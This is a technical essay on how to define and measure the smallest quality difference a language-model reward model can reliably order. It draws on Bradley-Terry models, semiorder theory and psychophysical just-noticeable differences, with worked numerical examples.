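# Measuring the smallest utility difference a reward model can detect

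## What it means for a reward model to have a resolution limit

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect the response's quality. Developers of large language models use reward models because human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every response that training produces. The scores are real numbers, so two different responses almost never tie, but the one with the higher score may not be better. A decent reward model will usually order two responses correctly when they differ greatly in quality, but its ordering may be little better than chance when they differ only slightly. The resolution limit of a reward model is the smallest real difference in quality that it still orders correctly at a stated rate.

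### Training and use

The usual way to train a reward model goes back to work such as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The developers took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer that produces words, and had the network output a single number instead. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and training pushed the score of the preferred response in each pair above that of the rejected one.

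The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of responses a and b. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the labeler preferred, so the score gap becomes an estimate of the log odds that a person would choose a over b. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from one set of assumptions. Each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, annotators split almost evenly between two responses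 of almost equal utility, so the labels are least reliable for the closest pairs.

Developers use the finished scores to rank responses, select among them and train on them. In best-of-n selection, they keep the highest-scoring of n responses generated for one prompt. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) uses n as high as 402. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Small differences matter in both methods. In best-of-n selection, for example, the best and second-best of 400 candidates will usually be much closer together than two picked at random.

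### Only gaps within a prompt carry meaning

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the scores only through their difference. Add a constant c to every score for one prompt and nothing happens:

$$(r_a + c) - (r_b + c) = r_a - r_b$$

Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss, so comparisons within a prompt can never determine c. The constant may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for rankings of any length. It also proves that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant have the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Intuitively, this is because the language model receives the same extra c whatever it answers. InstructGPT's developers used this freedom before reinforcement learning to shift all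 scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

A score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning alone, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that a response is correct. A score of 4.2 for an essay and 3.1 for a piece of code also doesn't show that the essay is better. The offsets do matter when someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, a problem that *Poolwise* (2026) addresses. Two reward models can agree on every pair of responses to the same prompt and still select different responses from the pool.

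Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted probabilities. If every gap doubles, the order of the responses stays the same, but a predicted 73% becomes 88%. The formula therefore fixes a unit for the score in principle, but in practice the units vary a good deal between reward models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the scores of ten reward models to a common range before comparing gaps across them.

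### The limit and the two thresholds

To define the limit exactly, one needs a measure of quality from outside the reward model. Let $u(x,y)$ be the utility of response y to prompt x on some stated scale, for instance the average rating of an expert panel. For two responses to one prompt, with a the better, write $\Delta u = u(x,a) - u(x,b)$ for the utility difference and $\Delta r = r_a - r_b$ for the score gap. Then let

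$$\psi(\delta) = P(\Delta r > 0 \mid \Delta u = \delta)$$

be the probability that the reward model orders a pair correctly when the true difference is δ. The resolution limit at rate p is the smallest δ for which ψ is at least p, there and at every larger difference. Someone has to choose p, and 75%, halfway between guessing and certainty, is a common choice. Someone also has to state which prompts and which sources of responses the probability covers, because the same reward model may have a fine limit on summaries and a coarse one on proofs. In the ideal case of a sharp limit, with ties below it and no errors above it, the preferences would form a semiorder, a relation in which one item beats another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

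Sun and colleagues use the same kind of function for human annotators, in which the chance of a correct label rises from one half towards one as the utility difference grows. They assume this shape rather than measure it. No published study appears to have measured the curve for language reward models and used it to determine a resolution limit.

The resolution limit is an amount of utility, measured in rating points or whatever unit u has. People who use a reward model have only its scores, so they need to know how large a score gap must be before they should act on it. This threshold is the tie tolerance ε, the largest score gap at which two responses count as equally good. It is measured in the units of the reward model's scores.

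Converting between the resolution limit and the tie tolerance takes more than knowing how many score units correspond to a rating point. The resolution limit is measured by fixing the utility difference and counting how often the score gap has the right sign. The tie tolerance is measured by fixing the score gap instead and counting how often the utility difference agrees with it, which depends on how common close pairs are.

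For example, suppose the score gap equals the utility difference plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. A pair with a true difference of 1 is then ranked correctly 84% of the time, whatever pool it comes from. But how often a score gap of 1 favors the better response depends on the pool. If the utility differences in the pool are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 2, the higher-scored response is better in 81% of pairs with that gap. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the figure is 67%. So even with the same reward model, a tolerance tuned on varied responses would be too small for near-duplicates.

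### Why average accuracy hides the limit

Benchmarks mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) adds half credit for equal scores. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports a stricter best-of-n accuracy, for which the preferred response has to outscore three rejected ones. Leaving exact ties aside, pairwise accuracy is an average of the curve ψ, weighted by how many test pairs lie at each utility difference:

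$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_\delta w(\delta)\,\psi(\delta)$$

Very different curves can have the same average. Imagine two reward models, Close and Even, named for where their errors fall. The test set has equal numbers of pairs at each of four utility differences on a seven-point quality rating.

| Utility difference | Close: correct | Even: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
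| 2 | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| All pairs | 90% | 90% |

Close and Even would tie on a leaderboard, but their resolution limits differ. If the required accuracy is 75%, Close's limit is between 0.5 and 1 point, while Even already meets the requirement at 0.5. If the required accuracy is 95%, Close's limit is still between 0.5 and 1, but Even has no limit in the tested range because it gets one pair in ten wrong however large the difference. Close never loses more than half a point by picking the wrong response, while Even sometimes loses three. Across the whole test set, always choosing the higher-scored response loses an average of 0.05 points per choice with Close and about 0.16 with Even.

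The tie on the leaderboard depends on the mix of pairs in the test set. If 70% of the pairs had a difference of 0.5 and the rest were spread evenly, Close would fall to 72%. If only 10% had a difference of 0.5, Close would rise to 96% and beat Even, which scores 90% in every case. Sun and colleagues compute the same effect for annotators. Under their assumptions, equally skilled annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly in one pool and 84% in another where the variance of the utilities is ten times as large.

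Published results rarely break accuracy down by utility difference, but their breakdowns by topic show large variation behind the averages. One Bradley-Terry reward model that Xie and colleagues trained on the small language model gemma-2b-it averaged 72% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of response pairs. It scored 95% on ordinary chat and 40% on the harder chat pairs, which is worse than guessing. Xie and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the training loss. The size of each update depends on how wrong the model is about a pair and how far apart the two responses are in its internal representation, so pairs with similar representations get weak updates even when the model ranks them incorrectly. After they reweighted the updates to compensate, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75% to 81%, while the overall average changed by little more than one point.

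This result shows that a reward model can be systematically weak on pairs that look alike, which is one reason to expect real curves to resemble Close more than Even on some kinds of prompt. It does not measure resolution, because the paired programs are far apart in utility. They differ in only one faulty line, so their representations are close, but one program works and the other does not.

The choice of test pairs also affects what a benchmark score can predict. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 reward models on mathematics problems to see how well accuracy predicts overoptimisation, in which selection for a higher score stops delivering a matching gain in true quality. Accuracy on pairs of human-written solutions and wrong answers from an unaligned GPT-4 explained at most about 3% of the variation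 in overoptimisation. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions and the wrong answers came from a range of models, accuracy explained between 60% and 82%. Both sets paired a right answer with a wrong one, so the utility difference had hardly changed. But the pairs differed in many other ways, including length, with the human solutions averaging 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A test of resolution has to hold such features steady so that it measures sensitivity to quality rather than to length.

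Luo and colleagues picked the pairs on which reward models disagreed most. The resulting ranking of ten models differed markedly from the one on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. One recent model came last, agreeing with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on only a quarter of its pairs. Because the judge was itself a language model, this is weak evidence about which reward model is best, but it is better evidence that rankings depend on the pairs used.

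### Calibration and decimals

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all pairs to which the Bradley-Terry formula assigns 70%, the favoured response should win 70% of the time. Calibration is usually summarised by the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to reward models. This is the average distance between predicted and observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

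A reward model can have good calibration without good resolution, or the reverse. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that grade single steps of reasoning, notes that the calibration error goes to zero for a predictor that returns the dataset average on every input. For pairs in random order, this means answering 50% each time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank any pair. Conversely, multiplying all scores of a calibrated reward model by ten makes its probabilities badly wrong, since a gap that used to mean 73% now means more than 99.99%, but it doesn't change the order of any pair or the resolution limit.

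Close and Even could also both be well calibrated if each prompt had one pair. Even would need a reward gap of about 2.2 on every pair, which corresponds to 90% confidence. Close would need a gap of about 0.4 on its hardest pairs and very large gaps elsewhere. The two models would then have equal accuracy and good calibration but different resolution limits.

In real reward models, accuracy and calibration tend to improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports three models with RewardBench accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91% and calibration errors of 27%, 11% and 5%, respectively. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration across models on RewardBench 2, weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small mistake in those categories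 can ruin a response, which makes confidence a less reliable guide to correctness. Neither result shows how accuracy changes with the utility difference.

The number of decimals in a score is the least informative measure of resolution. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally correct answers because the tournament has several events. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. It therefore scored two equally good answers 18 points apart and placed a wrong answer 0.5 points above a right one. Another reward model, ArmoRM, works on a scale of hundredths and gave 0.031 both to Farah's partner Juan Sebastián Cabal and to Martina Hingis,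 who was not a winner in 2019. Printing more digits would probably break that tie, but not necessarily in Cabal's favour.

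## Semiorders: preferences with a fixed threshold

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave the example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's worth of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five cubes' worth. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the person would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

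Indifference in this sense is not transitive, because a can tie with b, and b with c, while a beats c. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, report that the economist Armstrong gave a similar example with bread and cheese in 1939. They compare such cases to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. A rater reading 401 drafts of an essay, each very slightly worse than the last, would be in the same position as the coffee drinker.

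### The definition and an example

Luce's remedy was to build the threshold into the preference relation. Let $u$ be a utility function and δ a fixed threshold, and write $a \succ b$ for "a beats b". The relation is a semiorder if

$$a \succ b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(a) - u(b) > \delta$$

Two items tie when neither beats the other, which means their utilities differ by at most δ. Tied items can therefore still differ in utility.

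Take four responses W, X, Y and Z with utilities 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, and let the threshold be 1. There are six pairs:

| Pair | Utility difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W and X | 0.6 | Tie |
| X and Y | 0.6 | Tie |
| Y and Z | 0.8 | Tie |
| W and Y | 1.2 | Y beats W |
| X and Z | 1.4 | Z beats X |
| W and Z | 2.0 | Z beats W |

Every response ties with its neighbours, but Z beats W by twice the threshold. Someone who moved from Z down to W one neighbour at a time would lose 2 units of utility without noticing a loss at any step.

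### Weak orders and interval orders

Economists usually assume that preferences form a weak order, a ranking that allows ties. Ties in a weak order are transitive, so the items fall into groups of equally ranked items. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that this assumption implies almost perfect discrimination, since any difference in utility, however small, produces a preference.

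Rounding the utilities also gives a weak order, but it isn't a good substitute for a threshold because the result depends on whether a rounding boundary falls between two responses. If we round the four utilities down to whole numbers, W and X both get 0, Y gets 1 and Z gets 2. Y then beats X while W ties with X, although both differences are 0.6.

Interval orders are more general than semiorders. Each item gets a range of utility from a lower end $\ell$ to an upper end $h$, and a beats b only if a's whole range lies above b's:

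$$a \succ b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \ell(a) > h(b)$$

*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) interprets the length of an item's range as a perceptual threshold. If all ranges have the same length, the relation is a semiorder. If the lengths vary, some items are harder to place than others. For example, a long technical answer whose correctness depends on one obscure step might have a wide range and tie with both good and bad answers, while short answers to the same question are easy to tell apart.

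### The axioms and the forbidden patterns

The definition starts from utilities, but an experimenter often has only a list of verdicts. The axioms describe which lists could have come from a fixed threshold. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's original axioms to three, which apply to any items a, b, c and d:

1. No item beats itself.
2. If a beats b and c beats d, then a beats d or c beats b.
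3. If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats d or d beats c.

A fixed threshold δ satisfies these axioms. In axiom 2, a beats b and c beats d. If b is at least as good as d, then a is more than δ above d because it is more than δ above b. If d is better than b, then c beats b by the same reasoning. In axiom 3, a must be more than 2δ above c, so no fourth item can be within δ of both. Transitivity of preference also follows from the axioms. If a beats b and b beats c, axiom 2 requires that a beats c or b beats itself. Axiom 1 rules out the second case, so a beats c.

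For relations that are already transitive, axioms 2 and 3 each exclude one pattern of four items. Mathematicians call the patterns 2+2 and 3+1.

- **2+2:** a beats b and c beats d, but a and b each tie with both c and d.
- **3+1:** a beats b and b beats c, but d ties with all three.

An interval order can contain 3+1 but never 2+2. In the 3+1 pattern, d's range must stretch from a's range down to c's, so it contains all of b's range. That is impossible if all ranges have the same length.

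The two patterns account for every transitive relation on four items that is not a semiorder. Four named items can be arranged in 219 partial orders, which are transitive preference relations that may leave pairs tied. Twelve of these are 2+2 patterns, which leaves the 207 interval orders that Davis-Stober and colleagues report. Another 24 are 3+1 patterns, which leaves 183 semiorders. Of these, 75 are weak orders, and the other 108 have ties that are not transitive.

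### The Scott-Suppes theorem

Any preference relation produced by a fixed threshold satisfies the three axioms. Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. If a relation satisfies the axioms, the items can be assigned numbers so that a beats b exactly when a's number exceeds b's by more than 1. For a finite set, checking the axioms is therefore enough to determine whether the preferences fit some utility scale with a fixed threshold.

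Their proof builds the numbers from the verdicts alone. It first merges perfect substitutes, which are items that beat, lose to and tie with exactly the same items. It then orders the remaining items, ranking x at least as high as y if x beats everything that y beats and everything that beats x also beats y. Two items that tie with each other can still rank differently, because they may fare differently against a third. In the example, W and X tie, but Y beats W and only ties with X, so X ranks higher.

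The last step assigns the numbers from the bottom up. The lowest item gets 0. Each later item gets a number that meets three conditions:

- It is higher than all the numbers assigned so far.
- It is more than 1 above the highest item that the new item beats, if there is one.
- It is less than 1 above the lowest item that the new item ties with, if there is one among those already placed.

The axioms guarantee that such a number always exists. For the four responses, W gets 0. X ties with W and needs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.5. Y beats W but ties with X, so its number must be between 1 and 1.5, say 1.25. Z beats X and ties with Y, so its number must be between 1.5 and 2.25, say 1.8. The numbers 0, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.8 reproduce all six verdicts, although the last three differ from the original utilities.

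Bouyssou and Pirlot list more than ten later proofs of the finite theorem and explain why it fails for some infinite sets. If infinitely many items each beat the next and all lie between two fixed items, their utilities can't all be more than a threshold apart. This doesn't affect a test of a reward model, which always uses finitely many responses.

### What the verdicts leave undetermined

The theorem guarantees that a scale exists but not that there is only one. All the following assignments give the same six verdicts with a threshold of 1:

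| Assignment | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Built from the verdicts | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Compressed | 0 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| Stretched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Even the order of the gaps can change. The largest gap between neighbours is between Y and Z in the original utilities, but between X and Y in the second row.

Chains of verdicts do limit the distances between responses. The two ends of a chain of n preferences are more than n thresholds apart, and the two ends of a chain of n ties are at most n thresholds apart. Z beats W directly, and three ties connect them, so their distance is more than 1 threshold and at most 3. The compressed and stretched assignments come close to these limits or reach them. A larger set of items, such as Luce's 401 cups, would usually give tighter limits.

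All these distances are in thresholds, however, and we can't tell from the verdicts how many rating points one threshold equals. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that any preferences that can be represented with a threshold of 1 can also be represented with any other positive threshold. If we multiply the original utilities by 10 and use a threshold of 10, for example, every verdict stays the same. Determining a reward model's resolution limit therefore requires measurements of utility that don't come from the verdicts.

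With such measurements, in the ideal case, the threshold is at least as large as the largest difference that produced a tie and smaller than the smallest difference that produced a preference. If the four utilities are 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0, the largest tied difference is 0.8 and the smallest that produced a preference is 1.2, so the threshold is at least 0.8 and less than 1.2. More responses would narrow this range.

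Nor do the axioms show that the threshold is constant on the external scale. Suppose that a judge prefers a response only if its utility is more than 20% higher than the other's. The judge needs a difference of more than 0.2 when the worse response has a utility of 1, and more than 1 when it has a utility of 5. But taking logarithms turns the rule into a fixed threshold:

$$\ln u(a) - \ln u(b) > \ln 1.2$$

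The verdicts form a semiorder, although the threshold in the original units varies by a factor of five. Thresholds that vary with utility, which Luce considered, lead to the same class of relations as fixed ones. A reward model could therefore detect small differences among bad responses and only larger ones among good responses without violating the semiorder axioms.

### What the axioms can test

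An ordinary reward model always satisfies the semiorder axioms, so checking them does not test the model. Suppose it gives each response one fixed score, and a beats b when a's score exceeds b's by more than the tie tolerance ε. This rule is the definition of a semiorder, with the scores as utilities and ε as the threshold. A model that assigned those fixed scores by word count, or at random, would also satisfy the axioms.

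It is more useful to check whether the external utilities fit the same semiorder as the scores. Suppose that a reward model's scores, with some tolerance, give the six verdicts in the example, and that experts rate W, X, Y and Z at 1, 2, 4 and 5 points. Tied pairs then differ by at most 2 points and the other pairs by at least 3, so any threshold of at least 2 and less than 3 fits. If the ratings are 1, 4, 5 and 6 instead, the model ties W and X, which are 3 points apart, but prefers Z to X, which are 2 points apart. No fixed threshold on the experts' scale is consistent with both verdicts, even though the reward model satisfies all three axioms.

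The axioms can fail when nothing forces the verdicts to come from a single score, as with a pairwise judge, such as a language model that reads two responses together and picks a winner or declares a tie. If a beats b and b beats c but a doesn't beat c, no threshold on any utility scale fits. A 3+1 pattern suggests that one response is unusually hard to compare, and an interval order might still describe the verdicts.

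A 2+2 pattern also rules out interval orders. It could easily arise if a judge finds similar responses easier to compare. For example, given a correct and a flawed version of both an induction proof and a geometric proof, the judge might spot the error when comparing versions of the same proof but call every comparison between the two kinds of proof a tie. Its ability to discriminate would then depend on how alike the responses are as well as on their difference in utility, so a single resolution limit would be misleading.

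Pooling verdicts can break the axioms even if each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks four responses d, a, b, c from best to worst, and another ranks them a, b, c, d. If a response wins only when both judges agree, a beats b and b beats c, while d ties with all three, which is a 3+1 pattern. If the judges rank them a, b, c, d and c, d, a, b, the same rule produces a 2+2 pattern. Majority voting among three judges can produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

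An ensemble of reward models (several models that score the same response) would have this problem if it required unanimity. Averaging the models' scores and applying one tolerance would avoid it, because the average is a single score. This guarantees consistency but doesn't make the average more accurate.

Human labels can fully test the semiorder axioms only if labelers judge each pair separately and can declare a tie. Labelers who rank a whole set of responses, as they did for InstructGPT, cannot violate the axioms within one ranking because a ranking is a semiorder. Labelers who must pick a winner in every pair can violate transitivity, but their answers don't record ties.

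Such a test can check four responses at a time, because Scott and Suppes showed that a finite relation is a semiorder if every set of four items in it is one. Twenty responses contain 4,845 sets of four. Each set has six pairs, each with three possible verdicts, which makes 729 combinations, of which 183 are semiorders. A judge answering at random would pass on about 25% of sets. A judge that called everything a tie would pass on all of them, so the pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge declares a tie.

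### Testing noisy choices

A person or language-model judge sometimes answers the same question differently when asked again, so a single violation may be an accident. One approach is to assume that the judge's preferences vary. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' model, the judge draws a semiorder at random from an unknown distribution and answers according to it. The probability $p_{ab}$ that a beats b is then the total probability of all semiorders in which a beats b.

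This assumption limits which probabilities can occur together. If a beats b with probability $p_{ab}$ and b beats c with probability $p_{bc}$, both hold in the same semiorder with probability at least $p_{ab} + p_{bc} - 1$. Whenever both hold, axiom 3 requires that a beats d or d beats c. So

$$p_{ad} + p_{dc} \geq p_{ab} + p_{bc} - 1$$

Suppose a judge prefers a to b in 90% of trials and b to c in 90%. The two probabilities on the left, of preferring a to d and d to c, must then add up to at least 80%. If they are only 20% and 30%, no mixture of semiorders can explain the answers, however much the judge's preferences vary. But if the judge prefers a to b in only half of the trials, and b to c in only half, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality excludes nothing. This is a serious weakness for measuring resolution, because the judge's verdicts are likely to be least decisive on the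 closest pairs.

A complete test has to check many such conditions. The permitted probabilities form a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. Davis-Stober and colleagues report 563 faces for semiorders with four options and 75,834 for weak orders with five. They introduce a description of these solids based on network flows, which needs far fewer inequalities when there are many options. To test the data, a researcher then finds the permitted probabilities closest to the observed frequencies and checks whether chance could explain the remaining difference.

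Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober ran the first statistically adequate test of this kind on strict rankings, according to Davis-Stober and colleagues. They used five options per set, following a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky that had become the most influential evidence for intransitive preferences. People's varying choices were generally consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings. Every strict ranking is also a semiorder, so a mixture of semiorders fits the same choices. But the model of strict rankings does not allow ties, so this result is evidence for transitivity and not for a threshold.

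Testing for a threshold requires allowing a third answer, that neither option is better. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober allowed this answer when they tested mixtures of semiorders and of interval orders in *Ternary Paired Comparisons Induced by Semi- or Interval Order Preferences* (2011). They used only four options because they did not have a full description of the probabilities these mixtures permit for five.

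Another method avoids the polytope. Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, lists every possible pattern of answers, marks the patterns that violate an axiom, and estimates the probability θ that a judge's answers satisfy it. With three options and no ties, two of the eight possible patterns violate transitivity. The Bayesian estimate combines the observed counts with a prior weight for each pattern, and Karabatsos recommends a weight of half an observation. Karabatsos applied the method to 16 axioms, including transitivity.

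The same calculation would work for semiorders, but this prior would have too much influence. With 729 patterns, it would carry as much weight as 364.5 observations, most of them violations. Suppose that a judge compares the same four responses in 20 separate runs and satisfies the axioms in 18. The estimate of θ would be only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from random answers. A prior with just two categories, "satisfies" and "violates", and half an observation for each would give 88%.

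## Just-noticeable differences: thresholds as probabilities

A labeler who compares the same two essays on twenty different days will probably not give the same answer every time. The better essay might win 13 times and lose twice, with five ties. No single semiorder fits these answers, because a fixed threshold allows only one verdict per pair. Davis-Stober and colleagues model this variation by drawing a new semiorder for each answer. A simpler approach keeps one utility scale and adds random noise to each comparison. A small utility difference then makes a correct answer slightly more likely than a wrong one, with no point at which differences suddenly become detectable.

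### The psychometric function

Psychologists call the probability of a correct ordering, as a function of the utility difference, the psychometric function ψ. If a judge had a sharp threshold and guessed whenever two responses seemed equal, ψ would stay at 50% up to the threshold and then jump to 100%. With noise, ψ rises gradually.

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the utility difference at which ψ reaches a chosen rate, here 75%. The name is slightly misleading, because smaller differences still affect the judge's choices. On a logistic curve, for example, a judge orders 63% of pairs correctly at half the JND. If ψ never falls as the difference grows, the JND equals the resolution limit at 75%.

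A reward model usually gives a response the same score each time, so its ranking of a single pair hardly varies, but its errors differ from pair to pair. We therefore define ψ(1) over many pairs that all differ by 1 point, as the share that the model orders correctly, and the same formulas apply.

### Two formulas for the JND

The logistic curve is the one behind the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\psi(\Delta u) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\Delta u/\beta)}$$

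The scale β has the same units as utility, and a smaller β makes the curve steeper. To find the difference that gives a rate p, set ψ equal to p and solve:

$$\Delta u = \beta \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 75% the fraction is 3, so the JND is β ln 3, or about 1.10β. If β is half a rating point, the JND is 0.55 points.

The other common curve comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his model of paired comparison in 1927. In its simplest version, each item has a perceived value equal to its utility plus normally distributed noise. The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every item and is independent between items. The judge picks the item with the higher perceived value. When we subtract one perceived value from the other, the variances add up to 2σ², so the difference has a standard deviation of √2σ. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

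$$\psi(\Delta u) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta u}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Φ reaches 75% at 0.674, so the JND is 0.674 × √2σ, or about 0.95σ. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) uses the same definition under an older name, the difference limen. Some papers use σ for the noise in the difference rather than the noise on each item, which makes the JND 0.67σ.

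Both formulas depend on the chosen rate:

| Rate | Logistic (in units of β) | Thurstone (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 84% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |

Raising the required accuracy from 75% to 90% doubles the JND on the logistic curve. Two reward models with JNDs of 0.5 and 1 point might therefore be equally sensitive if one researcher used 75% for the first and another used 90% for the second. The shape of the curve also matters more when the required accuracy is high. The difference needed for 99% is 4.2 times the 75% JND on the logistic curve but only 3.4 times on Thurstone's.

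Thurstone's general model lets the noise differ between items and be correlated. The standard deviation of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

where ρ is the correlation. If the noise is 1 on one item and 2 on the other, with no correlation, the JND rises from 0.95 to 1.51. If it is 1 on both with a correlation of 0.5, the JND falls to 0.67. Two versions of the same proof may well share much of their noise, because anything that leads a judge to overrate one probably affects the other too. This would make them easier to compare with each other than with a different proof, which is how a 2+2 pattern can arise.

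### Noise and the tie threshold

A judge who may declare a tie has two separate properties. One is the amount of noise in the comparison, which sets the slope of the psychometric function. The other is how large a perceived difference has to be before the judge names a winner. To model both, let D be the perceived difference, equal to Δu plus normal noise with standard deviation s, and let γ be the tie threshold:

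- a wins if D is greater than γ.
- b wins if D is less than −γ.
- Otherwise the judge declares a tie.

If the judge has to pick a winner, we no longer see the ties. Consider two labelers, Ann and Ben. Ann's noise is 1 and she has no tie threshold, so she always has a preference, though sometimes a wrong one. Ben's noise is 0.8, but his tie threshold is 0.6, and he tosses a coin when he considers two responses tied.

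| Utility difference | Ann: correct when forced | Ben: correct when forced | Ben: ties when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 47% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 83.4% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 13% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.0% | 4% |

Their forced choices are almost identical. At a difference of 0.5, it would take more than 10,000 comparisons to distinguish 68.3% from 69.1% reliably. Even then, the conclusion would depend on assuming that the noise is exactly normal. Without an assumption about the noise's shape, forced choices can't reveal a tie threshold, because any curve that a threshold and guessing can produce could also come from a different noise distribution with no threshold.

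Recorded ties separate the two quantities. At a difference of 1, Ben names the better response in 69.1% of trials and the worse one in 2.3%. In the normal model, these frequencies give two equations:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{s} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{-1-\gamma}{s} = -2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = 0.8, and then γ = 0.6. This method still requires a model of the noise. If Ben's threshold varied from day to day, for example, the same equations would give the wrong values.

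When ties are possible, the JND can be defined in three ways. Ben's noise alone would give 0.54, the difference at which the better response has the higher perceived value in 75% of trials. When he is forced to choose, he picks the better response in 75% of trials at a difference of 0.70. When ties are allowed, he picks it that often only at a difference of 1.14. For a reward model used without a tie tolerance, all three values are the same.

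Biased guessing adds another problem. Suppose Ben picks the response on the left whenever he is undecided. At a difference of 0.5, he is correct in 92% of trials with the better response on the left and 45% with it on the right. The average is still 68%, so someone who pools the two orders would miss the bias. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend analysing the orders separately and letting judges report that they are undecided. In their simulations, allowing three answers gave more accurate estimates than forcing a choice. Early psychophysicists routinely let judges say they were undecided, but this went out of use when signal detection theory arrived.

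Some evidence weighs against assuming a tie threshold when judges couldn't report ties. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares a plain signal-detection model with one that includes an interval of indecision, within which participants guess, on data from 19 groups of forced choices. After a penalty for extra parameters, the plain model fitted better in 18 of the groups, and in all 19 when the interval was symmetric around zero. The participants may still have been undecided at times. Ann and Ben's choices would probably give the same result, since the penalty favors the model with fewer parameters when both fit about equally well.

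### Rao-Kupper and Davidson

Two classic models add ties to the Bradley-Terry formula. Write $\pi_a = \exp(r_a)$ for the strength of item a. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, and added a parameter θ of at least 1:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \theta\pi_b}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\pi_a\pi_b}{(\pi_a+\theta\pi_b)(\theta\pi_a+\pi_b)}$$

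Dividing the top and bottom of the win formula by $\pi_a$ shows where the threshold is:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a-r_b-\ln\theta))}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted right by ln θ. It is the same model as Ben's, with logistic instead of normal noise and a tie threshold of ln θ.

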